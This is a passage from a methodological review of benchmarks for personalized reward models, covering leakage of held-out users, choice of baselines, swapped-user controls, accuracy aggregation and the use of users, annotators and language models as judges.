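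A benchmark can also fail to test new users because it has too few users to hold any out. Wang and colleagues used two datasets, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, whose names give the number of simulated users. In UF-P-2, one user always prefers the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. The same two users appear in training and testing, and only the prompts are new. With 7,516 training examples, a technique can learn both users' preferences thoroughly before testing. It then only has to recognise which user it has been given, and one pair of responses on which the two disagree could be enough for that. This is a legitimate test of whether a technique can tell two known users apart, but success would not show that it could adapt to a third.

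For PersonalLLM, Wang and colleagues included 20 new users in the test set alongside the 100 from training. They took 1,000 test examples from each group but reported one accuracy for all 2,000. A combined score of 61% could mean 61% for both groups, or 68% for training users and 54% for new ones.

Some methods can adapt to new users but have been tested only on users from their training data, which is an easier test. Barreto and colleagues point out that Poddar and colleagues evaluated their method this way.

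### Leaks through tuning and feature discovery

A user is no longer held out if that user's labels influence any shared choice, such as the number of reward functions or when to stop training. The effect can be large in a small benchmark. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on the 50 labels from the two held-out users and keeps the best. If all 20 guessed at random and independently, the best would score about 63% on average, instead of 50%. Real settings make similar predictions to one another, so the gain would usually be smaller, but a few points are enough to make a method look better than another when it isn't.

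Ryan and colleagues avoided this by choosing every method's settings on their separate group of validation users. Shenfeld and colleagues' validation set contains only seen users, which protects the test labels but may favour settings that work best for seen users. In their experiments, starting training from random values made results less stable, particularly for new users. Cai and colleagues chose the number of training epochs by "held-out evaluation on each dataset", which could mean evaluation on seen or new users. With only eight users, six of them for training, a researcher can tune by holding out each training user in turn.

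The same rule applies to methods that first identify what users disagree about. PReF starts by decomposing the table of labels into a few underlying patterns. Researchers must remove the held-out users' rows before this step, or those users' tastes will help define the patterns before the test begins.

Test users' data can leak into baselines too. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned a generic model on everything except the test users' target labels, so its training data included those users' context labels. The model couldn't link these labels to particular people, but the test users were not strictly held out. Training a second copy without these labels would show how much they helped.

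A researcher can check for leakage by replacing every label from the held-out users with a coin toss and rerunning the whole procedure, including the tuning. Over many repetitions, accuracy on those users should average 50%. A higher average means that test labels are influencing the model.

### Leaks within a conversation

A split can put pairs from the same conversation in both the context and test labels. Suppose a user rates three responses, and the pair A–B is a context label while A–C is a test label. If all rankings of the three are equally likely and A beat B, then A also beats C two times in three. A technique that only remembers which response won before would score 67% without learning anything about the user's taste. If the context labels show that the user preferred A to B and B to C, they already imply that A beats C.

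Conversations with several turns leak test labels more directly. Each PRISM conversation continued with the participant's favourite model, so the history of the second turn contains the response that won the first. A technique that receives the second turn as context can find the answer to a test pair from the first turn in that history.

Researchers can prevent this leak by assigning each conversation entirely to context or to testing, but this leaves less data than the number of pairs suggests. The median PRISM user in PersonalRewardBench has 22 pairs but only five conversations, perhaps two for context and three for testing. Researchers can check an existing split for leaks by scoring the test pairs that share a conversation with a context label separately from the rest. Much higher accuracy on the shared pairs is a strong sign of a leak.

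### Held-out users who are not really new

Held-out simulated users can have nearly the same preferences as users seen in training. In Bose and colleagues' most diverse simulation, PersonalLLM's parameter α is only 0.001, so almost every user is a copy of one of its ten reward models. Each held-out user closely matches about 100 of the 1,000 seen users, and LoRe only has to identify from nine labels which of the ten known sets of preferences the user has. It scored 94.3% on seen users and 93.3% on held-out ones.

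A small gap like this is a warning sign but not proof. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues found gaps of less than one point for every method they tested, although the users were real people. Few of those methods beat the generic baseline, so the gaps were probably small because most methods learned little about individuals in either group.

The problem is milder with Shenfeld and colleagues' 84 users. Their preferences come from seven attributes with two opposite traits each, and each trait belongs to 12 users. After a random split, about ten users with any given trait remain in training, so the held-out users have new combinations of traits already seen in training. A harder test would hold out a whole attribute. For example, holding out everyone with a preference about humour would leave 60 users for training and 24 for testing, and the training data would contain no preferences about humour.

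The second design of Barreto and colleagues applies this idea to reward models by leaving one out of training entirely. This is a much better test of new tastes, but several of PersonalLLM's reward models come from the same developers, so models closely related to the held-out one may remain in training. It would be safer to leave out each family of related models together.

The other weakness is a filter that puts the generic baseline at a disadvantage. Before training, the researchers removed all pairs on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority. With eight reward models, that leaves only pairs that split them five to three or four to four. If one reward model is held out from a four–four split, the remaining seven favour the opposite side by four to three, so a generic baseline that has perfectly learned their majority view will always be wrong about the held-out model.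 On five–three splits, it will be right 62.5% of the time on average. The filter could therefore account for part of any advantage that personalized methods show in this experiment. Selecting pairs using only the training reward models would avoid the problem.

### Public data in the tested model's training

Chatbot Arena, PRISM and TL;DR have been public for years, so a language model may already have learned from their test labels. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned Gemini 2.5 on the public Arena data. Both versions they tried were slightly more accurate on Chatbot Arena without information about the user than with it, whereas on PRISM the information helped.

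The evidence is weak because each result comes from a single run and the differences are below two points. Gemini may just be good at predicting what Arena visitors like. A stronger test would compare accuracy on the public labels with accuracy on new labels from similar people, collected after the model's training ended. An unusually large drop on the new labels would suggest memorisation. New benchmarks can guard against this by keeping some users' labels private.

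### How many context labels to allow

The number of context labels can change which method wins. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with the method of Poddar and colleagues on their simulated users:

| Context labels | PReF | Method of Poddar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 78 |
| 10 | 83 | 80 |
| 20 | 85 | 80 |

(The paper describes these scores as win rates in one place and in another as AUC, a measure of how well a model separates preferred from rejected responses.)

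The methods are about equal with five labels, but PReF is clearly ahead with 20. A benchmark that allowed only five would have missed the difference. Benchmarks should therefore fix several numbers of labels in advance, such as 0, 5, 10 and 20, and report the score at each. The score at zero is what a method achieves without any information about the user, so any improvement on it comes from the context labels.

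A curve of accuracy against the number of labels per user has to include the same users at every point. Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 percentage points per label as the number of context labels increased from 2 to 15. But at each point they included only users with at least that many labels, so the points with the most labels cover only the site's most active users. If those users' preferences are easier to predict, accuracy would rise even if the extra labels were useless. A benchmark can avoid this by choosing only users who have enough labels for the largest budget, then giving the methods fewer of those labels at the smaller budgets.

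Every label that a method uses for a new user should count towards the budget, including any set aside for checking, such as the context labels SynthesizeMe uses to test its guesses about a user. All methods should also receive the same context pairs. If a method can choose its own questions, as PReF does, researchers should also test it with random questions, to separate the benefit of better questions from the benefit of a better model. With small budgets, results depend heavily on which labels are selected, so Bose and colleagues averaged over 20 random selections at each point.

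A rising curve doesn't prove that a method has learned from the labels, because context prompts also show which topics a user asks about. To test for this, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the context pairs, and kept only the cases in which this should reverse the user's choice on the test pair. Models that received the context pairs in their prompts changed their prediction in about 14% of cases. Wang and colleagues' method, which uses the context pairs to adjust some of the model's weights, changed its prediction in 78%.

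### When to split by time

A random split mixes a person's earlier and later choices, so a method may learn from a choice made in June and then predict one made in May. This is fine for a benchmark of stable tastes, but misleading as evidence that a product will keep working as users return, because their interests change and they get used to a chatbot's style.

For that claim, each user's earlier conversations should supply the context labels, and their later ones should supply the test labels. The shared parts of the technique should also learn only from labels that predate the test period, whichever user they come from. Otherwise, they could learn about topics or fashions that had not yet appeared when the test period began.

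Published benchmarks rarely train on a user's earlier choices and test on later ones. Bose and colleagues describe their curve as showing users who gradually build up conversations, but they split the data at random. Shenfeld and colleagues came closer in a study where 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF learned each person's preferences from the first 15 choices and was tested on the last 15, without the volunteers knowing about the division. That order matches real use, though one short task can't show whether a preference lasts for months. The 530 PRISM participants who returned after two years could provide a test over a much longer period, with their original ratings as context.

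### Repeating a random split

Bose et al. and Cai et al. both repeated their experiments 20 times, dividing the same users differently each time. This is good practice because a single split might put all the unusual people in one group. But the repetitions aren't independent evidence, because they reuse the same users. TL;DR has 40 eligible annotators, so 20 splits produce 400 results for held-out users, about ten per person. Cai et al. nevertheless report statistically significant improvements based on 20 splits.

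The worked example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the personalized model's 12 extra correct labels include five from each of two users, one from each of two others, and none from the remaining four. With 25 test prompts per user, the users' advantages are 20, 20, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 percentage points, which average 6. The standard error across the eight users is 3.1 points, so the average is just under two standard errors from zero.

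There are 28 ways to hold out two of the eight users. This example assumes that each person's result doesn't depend on who else is in training. If a researcher ran all 28 splits and treated them as independent experiments, the standard error would appear to be 1.0 point, and the same average would be almost six standard errors from zero. Repeating each split with a different random seed would shrink the apparent standard error further, although the benchmark would still contain only eight people.

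Collecting more labels from the same people has a similar limit. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on how far a model's average error on its data can be from its error in the whole population. The bound depends on the number of users m and the number of labels per user n through the expression

(variation within users / n + variation between users) / m.

More labels per user shrink only the first term. The second falls only when the benchmark includes more people.

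## Choosing baselines and scoring each user

In the worked example, the personalized reward model predicts 140 of the 200 test labels correctly and the generic baseline predicts 128. The 12 extra correct predictions may come from information about the eight users, but a better underlying model, more training data or a fault in the files could also produce them. For each of these other explanations, the benchmark needs a baseline that can rule it out.

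### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What it predicts | What a personalized model rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A random choice | The model has learned nothing |
| Generic reward model trained on the same data | One choice for everybody | The gain comes from learning what people in this dataset usually like |
| Majority choice | Whatever most users chose on the same pair | A better generic model could have done as well |
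| One model per user | The user's choice, from that user's labels alone | Learning from other users adds nothing |
| Demographics only | The choice of someone with the user's age, country and so on | The model relies on group averages |
| Another user's context labels | The choice of the wrong user | Anybody's labels would have helped as much |

Chance accuracy is 50% when there are two responses in random order, and lower if users can call a tie. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to reproduce the judgments of 32 annotators who could prefer either response or neither, so a random guess was right a third of the time.

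A score far above chance can also be a sign of a bug. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the released code for LoRe formatted each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the preferred response from the punctuation alone, and accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%. When both responses had the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model LoRe starts from. Bose and colleagues told them privately that the bug had affected LoRe's published accuracies, which presumably include the 71.0% on PRISM. A generic baseline trained on the same faulty files would also have scored close to 98%, which would have exposed the problem.

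The generic baseline must learn from the same labels as the personalized model. In the PRISM experiments of Cai and colleagues, the existing reward model Skywork-Reward scored 59.5% without further training. A generic Bradley-Terry model trained on PRISM scored 64.4%, and their personalized method, built on Skywork-Reward, scored 64.9%. Generic training alone therefore provides 4.9 of the 5.4 points that the personalized method gains over the original Skywork-Reward.

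Eldagla and colleagues made a similar comparison within a single model by splitting each user's reward into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, the full model was three points more accurate than the pretrained one. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the shared part accounted for the whole gain.

A generic baseline can also be so weak that it exaggerates the gains from personalization. Ma and colleagues trained several 8-billion-parameter Llama models for Personalized RewardBench. On lifestyle questions, the generic model scored 57.5%. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which learns to predict a user's choices from earlier ones, scored 66.5%, and the method of Poddar and colleagues scored 67.3%. InternLM2-7B, an existing reward model with no information about the users, scored higher than all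 three, at 71.7%.

When all users answer the same questionnaire, researchers can calculate the best score any generic model could get, which is the score from always predicting the majority choice. Suppose the eight users agree on 10 of the 25 test pairs, split six to two on another 10, and split five to three on the last 5. The majority choice then matches 80 + 60 + 25 = 165 of the 200 labels, or 82.5%. A better generic model could therefore beat the personalized model's 70%, so the 12 extra labels don't show that personal information was needed. If the personalized model had predicted 170 labels correctly, no generic model could have matched it. The majority choice is useful only as an upper limit for comparison, because calculating it requires the test labels.

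Training one model per user shows whether a method benefits from pooling data, but this baseline's strength depends on how many labels each user has. It does well in Dong and colleagues' experiments, where a single simulated user can have 100,000 labels. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports the opposite for product reviews from LongLaMP, a benchmark of longer personal texts. Reward models trained on individual users were worse than one trained on all users at selecting the best of several candidate reviews.

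Demographics are a useful baseline because a model's predictions might reflect only what is typical of a user's age group or country. On PRISM, Ryan and colleagues gave three sizes of Llama model each participant's demographic details but no earlier choices. Accuracy was between 53.9% and 55.0%, compared with 51.7% to 54.4% without any information about the participant. Their method, SynthesizeMe, which uses past interactions, reached 57.8% with the largest model and 55.2% with the middle one, but only 52.2% with the smallest, where demographics did better. They conclude that past interactions are more useful than demographics, but among the prompted models this is clear only for the largest.

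### Giving the method another user's labels

In a swapped-user control, researchers keep the trained model fixed, replace each test user's context labels with another user's, and score the predictions against the original user's choices. If accuracy stays the same, the gain did not come from learning the individual user's preferences. Suppose the personalized model in the worked example scored 70% with the right labels and 69% with the wrong ones (again invented numbers). Five of its six points over the generic baseline would then come from something any user's labels provide, such as examples of the task.

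Comparison with a model that sees no examples can't, alone, separate the benefit of seeing a person's own judgments from the benefit of seeing anyone's. He and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 9.9 points by showing a language model some of an annotator's earlier judgments, often with the annotator's spoken reasoning, but their main baseline received no examples. The 9.9 points is also the largest gain among many combinations of model, type of example and number of examples.

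Ryan and colleagues compared the personas that SynthesizeMe infers with short statements PRISM participants had written about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched its own user's statement and whether it strongly matched a random user's. Personas from the 70-billion-parameter model matched their own user's statement 56.1% of the time and a random user's 46–47% of the time. Personas from the 8-billion-parameter model matched their own user's statement only 50.2% of the time. Much of a typical persona therefore describes what many people want. This fits a result in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, where a language model choosing among 64 candidate texts did no worse without the SynthesizeMe persona than with it.

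Eldagla and colleagues compared each user's own reward function with one fitted to a randomly chosen other user. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference in accuracy was about zero. To check that their method could find personal preferences, they created 60 simulated users with known, conflicting tastes. For these users, a user's own reward function beat another user's by 40 points. They also planted two opposed preferences in the PRISM data, and their method recovered both. A positive control like this makes a null result much more informative, because it shows that the method can work. The method could still miss real preferences that are weaker than the planted ones or take a different form.

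A drop in accuracy after a swap is harder to interpret, because another user's history usually covers different topics. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied this with a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories, given six earlier articles from the same user. This is a classification task without preference pairs, but the control works the same way.

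| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and similarity | 78.4% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| The most similar other user's | 75.8% |
| None, hidden only during the test | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Swapping a user's history for a random other user's lowers the score by 10.1 points, but a model given the user's own history scores only 2.3 points higher than one trained without histories. Most of the drop occurs because the wrong history misleads a model that has learned to rely on histories. Hiding the history only during the test also exaggerates its value, at 4.8 points, because the model has never learned to work without one. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the articles with only their category names, a random swap still lowered the score by 8.7 points, which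 suggests that topic explains most of the original drop. On users absent from training, a person's own history beat the most similar user's by only 0.65 points (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2).

When everyone labels the same pairs in a shared questionnaire, swapping one user's data for another's changes the labels but not the topics. With eight users, researchers can try all seven possible replacements for each person and average the results. When users write their own prompts, the replacement should come from someone with similar topics and a similar number of labels.

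The swap must also happen after training. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), an audit of recommender systems, points out that a model trained on swapped data learns the new pairing. If Anna always arrives with Ben's history, Ben's history becomes a reliable sign that the user is Anna. Romanova and colleagues trained a model with each user's history always replaced by that of the same similar user, and it scored 78.9%, almost as high as with the right histories. The model may have learned to recognize users by their replacement histories or learned from the similar articles in them, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Like the audit, a benchmark should compare a method with its swapped version to test whether it has tied its information to the right user, and separately with a trained generic model to test whether the information helps.

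### The PersonalRewardBench comparison

Ryan and colleagues compared prompted language models, three earlier personalized reward models and a generic fine-tuned reward model on Chatbot Arena and PRISM. These are their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 95% intervals. VPL is the method of Poddar and colleagues, and PAL represents each user as a mixture of a few typical users.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
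|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no user information | 53.7% ± 4.1 | 52.8% ± 1.2 |
| Prompted, demographics | Not available | 54.1% ± 1.2 |
| Prompted, running notes about the user | 58.1% ± 4.1 | 54.2% ± 1.2 |
| Prompted, SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 61.6% ± 4.0 | 55.2% ± 1.3 |
| GPO | 56.7% ± 4.1 | 56.5% ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 54.9% ± 5.7 | 58.2% ± 1.8 |
| PAL | 56.7% ± 5.8 | 54.2% ± 1.7 |
| Generic fine-tuned reward model | 68.3% ± 5.5 | 64.3% ± 1.7 |
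| The same, with personas | 67.3% ± 5.5 | 63.1% ± 1.7 |
| The same, with personas and examples | 69.7% ± 5.3 | 62.7% ± 1.7 |

The generic model beats GPO, VPL and PAL by at least 11 points on Chatbot Arena and 6 on PRISM, and the intervals don't overlap. It also beats them with the smaller and larger Llama models, in every comparison Ryan and colleagues had the hardware to run. But the test is small. The percentages and interval widths fit a Chatbot Arena test set of 284 pairs, or about three for each of the 89 test users. If so, the generic model predicted 194 pairs correctly, compared with 191 when personas were added and 198 when both personas and examples were added. The narrower intervals for GPO and the prompted models fit 568 judgments, probably because the models judged each pair in both orders. In that case, those intervals are too narrow, because two judgments of the same pair are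 not independent.

The main caveat is that the generic model was trained on unfiltered data. Because it doesn't need context labels, it could learn from people who had supplied only one or two, which gave it about 23,000 training examples from Chatbot Arena. The entire filtered dataset has only 1,338 pairs. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning one model on all the available data worked better than these personalized methods as Ryan and colleagues trained them, but not that personalization would fail with equal data. The last three rows of the table are the fairest comparison because they all start from the unfiltered data. In those rows, personas changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

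Cai and colleagues' results suggest that unequal data explains much of the gap. They gave generic and personalized methods the same PRISM users to learn from, and GPO, VPL and the fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe all scored between 64.2% and 64.4%, almost the same as the generic model. PAL and LoRe were one to three points behind. So with matched data the personalized methods caught up, but most still gained nothing from knowing the user. Cai and colleagues' best score was 65.3%, but that version starts from a newer Skywork model than most of the others. With the older one, its lead over the generic baseline was half a point on PRISM and one point on TL;DR.

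*P-GenRM* reports larger gains than Ryan and colleagues on the same filtered data. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, while a new run of the generic baseline scored 67.2% and 63.3%. Averaging over 16 sets of scoring criteria written for the user and eight based on similar users raised P-GenRM's scores to 75.9% and 68.1%. The paper's margins of error are standard errors over five runs, so they aren't directly comparable to Ryan and colleagues' 95% intervals, which would be more than twice as wide for the same data. Without the averaging, P-GenRM's lead over the generic baseline is about two standard errors on Chatbot Arena and two and a half on PRISM.

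P-GenRM also provides something close to a swapped-user control. When it scored responses using only the preferences of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. The drop is good evidence that it uses information about the particular user. However, the PRISM score is well below the generic baseline, so other people's preferences probably misled the model, as the random histories did in the news experiment. P-GenRM was also trained on evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 model and then with reinforcement learning, which could make it a better judge for any user. A version trained the same way without user histories would show how much of the gain comes from personalization.

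### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on Personalized Soups, TL;DR and PersonalLLM, mostly using the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model. A shared reward model with a learned vector for each user, trained partly on a generic objective, was the most accurate on all three datasets. Training a separate model for each user came second, up to 6% behind. Retrieving three of the user's most relevant earlier choices and putting them in a prompt did little better than guessing, which they attribute to the language model's small size.

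On TL;DR, where personalization helped least, all the methods except retrieval performed about equally. A benchmark with little disagreement therefore can't separate good personalized methods from bad ones. The ranking of methods also depends on whether users are new. With 30 to 300 labels from a new PersonalLLM user, GPO was nearly as accurate as models trained on 100,000 labels from that user. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than the generic baseline.

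The shared model with user vectors won on average accuracy, but it only partly captured the preferences of User 8 in PersonalLLM. A model trained only on User 8's labels did capture them. User 8 agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs, so even a generic model that predicted the majority perfectly would be wrong about this user two times out of three. The average hid this problem because it covers eight users, and raising User 8's accuracy from 33% to 90% would add only about seven points.

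Dong and colleagues also tested for side effects, which they call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that performed well on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and fine-tuned it for individual users. After training on PersonalLLM or Personalized Soups, it predicted the users' choices better but lost up to 20% on safety and reasoning tests. Training on TL;DR caused little change. The two datasets with losses have simulated users with strong and sometimes artificial preferences, so the loss might be smaller for real people. Any fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier skills. A benchmark should therefore run the same tests on a generic model fine-tuned on the same data, and attribute only the additional loss to personalization.

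### Pooled and user-averaged accuracy

Researchers can calculate accuracy over many users in two ways. Pooled accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of labels. User-averaged accuracy is the mean of the users' individual accuracies, so every user counts equally. The two are identical in the worked example because everyone has 25 test labels, but they can differ widely when some users have many more labels than others.

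Suppose one user has 900 test labels and nine others have 10 each. A method predicts 80% of the first user's labels and 50% of everyone else's. (These numbers are invented.) Then

pooled accuracy = (720 + 45) / 990 = 77%

user-averaged accuracy = (80% + 9 × 50%) / 10 = 53%.

The method works well for one person and no better than chance for the other nine. A second method that scored 75% for the heavy user and 60% for the others would rank lower on pooled accuracy, at 74%, but higher on the user average, at 61.5%.

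Pooled accuracy is right for a claim about requests. If a company's heaviest customer really sends 91% of its traffic, the first method will make fewer mistakes. Most claims about personalized alignment are instead about people, such as how well a method would serve the next person to sign up, and these call for user-averaged accuracy. The number of labels per person in a benchmark also often reflects how researchers recruited them more than how much they would use a product. The disadvantage of averaging over users is that a score based on 10 labels counts as much as one based on 900, although chance alone can easily move the 10-label score by 16 points. Intervals for a user average need to account for this, as a later section explains.

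Published results use both methods. Cai and colleagues average over users, while Ryan and colleagues' percentages fit simple fractions of the total number of pairs, which indicates pooling. *P-GenRM* uses a third method, grouping PRISM users' preferences into clusters and averaging over the clusters. The cluster average, 65.2%, is almost the same as the pooled score, 65.3%, although individual clusters range from 58% to 75%. Scoring by cluster helps show whether a method neglects small groups, but a cluster can still contain individuals whom the method serves badly.

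### Every user's score, and the contested pairs

A benchmark with eight users can report each user's score for each method, along with the number of test labels behind it. This would show whether most of the 12 extra labels came from one or two people, and whether the personalized model did worse than the generic one for any user. With 25 labels, each score has a standard error of about nine points, so small differences between users mean little.

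Larger benchmarks can report average accuracy for the worst-served users. For their method on PRISM, Cai and colleagues report 64.8% overall but 37.9%, which is below chance, for the worst-served tenth of the users seen in training. Low scores partly reflect bad luck, so selecting the users with the lowest scores makes their average too low. If a method had a true accuracy of 65% for every user and each had 15 independent test labels, the lowest tenth would still average about 43%. To avoid this bias, researchers can use half of each user's test labels to find the worst-served users and the other half to score them.

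Small samples can also make the benefits look concentrated in a few people. Romanova and colleagues had about five test items per user, and in one of their models 10% of users accounted for 51% of the total effect of swapping histories. Shuffling the results among users removed any real differences between people, but the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, stayed at 0.76.

Accuracy on contested pairs shows whether a gain comes from telling users apart. In the invented questionnaire, where the eight users agree unanimously on 10 of the 25 test pairs, the results might break down like this:

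| Test pairs | Labels | Generic baseline | Personalized model | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 80 | 66 correct | 75 correct | 80 correct |
| Contested | 120 | 62 correct | 65 correct | 85 correct |
| All | 200 | 128 correct | 140 correct | 165 correct |

Nine of the 12 extra labels are on pairs where all eight users chose the same response, so a model can get them right without knowing who is asking. On the contested pairs, accuracy rises only from 52% to 54%, while following the majority would give 71%.

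## Judging generated responses: the user, other people or a language model

The scores described so far measure how well a method predicts choices between existing responses. New responses have no labels, so the user, another person or a language model has to judge them. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to pick the better response, here usually on behalf of a described user.

### Why accurate predictions can lead to poor responses

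A reward model can improve responses by picking the best of N drafts (best-of-N sampling) or by guiding further training of the language model. Both methods search for unusually high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality.

Suppose a reward model's score for each draft is the user's true reward plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. This model would rank 75% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. If it picked the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, however, that draft would on average be better than the average draft by only half as much as its score suggests, because error would account for the other half of its lead. The errors may also be larger on new drafts, which can be unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

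Training can make this worse. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to train a language model with half a billion parameters, then scored its responses from 0 to 1. The language model averaged about 0.14 before training. Training with the reward model InternLM2-20B lowered the average to 0.08, with scores below 0.01 in two of the three subjects. Yet InternLM2-20B had picked the preferred response in 63% to 67% of their benchmark's fixed pairs. The researchers had turned off the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, which probably made such failures more likely.

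InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six models on fixed pairs, at 49% to 59%, but it produced the second-best responses both in training and in best-of-16 sampling. It largely explains the low correlations mentioned earlier between accuracy and response quality. Without it, the correlation would rise from 0.26 to 0.7 for best-of-16 and from 0.37 to 0.9 for training. Correlations that depend so heavily on one model can't show whether accuracy predicts quality. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy figure rests on roughly a thousand pairs, which makes the accuracies precise, but the correlations still rest on only six models.

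Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, checked these responses against each user's rubric, and no user read them. The experiment compares accuracy on fixed pairs with this model's judgments, so its value depends on how closely those judgments match the ones users would have made.

### Asking the user

The most direct approach is to ask people to judge responses written for them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people compared answers to their own queries that a language model wrote with and without their personal memories. The researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

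| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary: use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive: use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under ordinary instructions, people had no clear preference. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, and its standard error is at least about 3 points, since at most 821 usable judgments came from this condition. The gap under aggressive instructions is much larger and favours the answers without memory. The researchers selected these pairs because memory changed the answer substantially, so the figures don't measure how often memory helps with everyday queries.

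The result also depended on which model wrote the answers. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the memory-based answer more often than the alternative when GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) or Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%) wrote the answers, but less often when Gemini 3.1 Pro did (30.7% to 59.5%). No weighted average of these three results gives the overall figures for ordinary instructions, so the two sets of percentages must cover partly different judgments. If the mix of models also differed between the three instructions, that difference could explain some of the trend in the table.

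One participant asked when to set aside time to finish a presentation. The answer generated with memory scheduled the main session for noon because the participant's profile listed noon as their most productive time. The answer generated without memory suggested late morning or early afternoon and included a question about the deadline. The participant rated the answer without memory "much better" but didn't explain why.

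Users know best which response they prefer, but their choices don't show why. In the study's statistical model, the strongest predictors of a preference for the memory-based answer were more headings and greater length. Some participants may therefore have chosen it for its layout rather than its use of memory. Users can also prefer an answer with a mistake they didn't notice, so factual accuracy needs a separate check.

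The main drawback is cost, since the same people have to come back to read every new method's responses.

### Asking other people

Paid annotators are easier to recall than users, but they have to guess what someone else would want. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, tested this approach on real chat histories from the dataset WildChat. It divides personalization into three stages:

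1. **Extraction.** A language model reads a user's past conversations and lists lasting facts and preferences, such as "user is a Java developer". Annotators judge whether the conversations support each one.
2. **Relevance.** For a new prompt, annotators and language models decide which of these attributes should affect the response.
3. **Generation.** Five language models answer the prompt using the attributes that most annotators had marked as relevant. Annotators compare each answer with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

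The same three annotators worked on all three stages. In the first, they doubted or rejected more of the attributes drawn from real conversations than of those drawn from synthetic ones. A common error was treating one event as a lasting trait, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone was learning French. In the second stage, each annotator marked about 20% of attributes as relevant, while the language models marked 40% to 60%. The language models agreed with one another more than the annotators did.

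In the third stage, 54.6% of personalized responses did no better than the generic version. This figure includes neutral ratings, and the average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalization. Similarly, in the memory study, participants did not prefer the memory-based answer in 61.3% of comparisons under ordinary instructions.

Five language models also rated the responses, and all of them gave higher average scores than the annotators, from 3.41 to 4.02. Their correlations with the annotators' average ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. The annotators' own ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with each other, so a fourth annotator of the same kind would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the first three. The best LLM judges were therefore not far behind another annotator. Their inflated scores are the more serious problem. Llama-3.3-70B had both the highest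 correlation and the highest average rating, which shows that a judge can rank responses fairly well and still exaggerate how much personalization helps.

The annotators' task also differed from a real user's experience. The new prompts came from a separate instruction dataset, so the users had never asked those questions. The annotators rated each response separately for every relevant attribute, as if nothing else mattered. Someone may be both a programmer and in a hurry, and only that person knows which should decide the length of an answer.

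An outsider can check whether a response is accurate, answers the question and fits the recorded facts. In the presentation example, an outsider could confirm that the profile mentions noon and might reasonably prefer the answer that used it. But the outsider wouldn't know whether the user already had lunch plans, or would find the reference to their habits helpful or intrusive. Better instructions or more annotators won't supply that information, and three outsiders who agree may share an assumption about people with that profile. Zhang and colleagues themselves conclude that the user should ideally be the judge.

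### Asking a language model

LLM judges are cheap and always available, and they usually give one of two kinds of score. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's response to another's, often with a tie counted as half a win. Equally good systems score 50%. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the other system is, because almost any method can beat a weak one. A rubric score measures how well a single response meets a list of the user's wishes. This makes the judge's task more concrete, but it requires knowing those wishes in advance.

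Ma and colleagues checked their rubric judge against human ratings of their benchmark's 2,830 pairs. The judge and the human raters favoured the same response in 97.5% of the pairs, but these were easy to tell apart because only one response in each pair followed the rubric. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rubric-avoiding responses averaged 0.12 from the raters and 0.39 from the judge. In the best-of-16 experiment, the same judge had to separate reward models whose average scores were as close as 0.190 and 0.189. Agreement on the easy pairs is weak evidence that it can make such fine distinctions. The human raters were also outsiders, rather than the users themselves.

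*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides a harder test because the users themselves chose between the responses. It compared several judges on the 291 pairs for which users had a strong preference.

| Judge | Agreed with the user | Picked the memory-based answer |
|---|---|---|
| The users themselves | – | 45.0% |
| Always pick the answer without memory | 55.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, shown the memories | 58.1% | 67.2% |
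| GPT-5.2, also given explicit criteria | 59.6% | Not reported |
| Skywork reward model, shown the memories | 52.9% | 81.1% |
| Skywork, not shown the memories | 58.8% | 19.6% |
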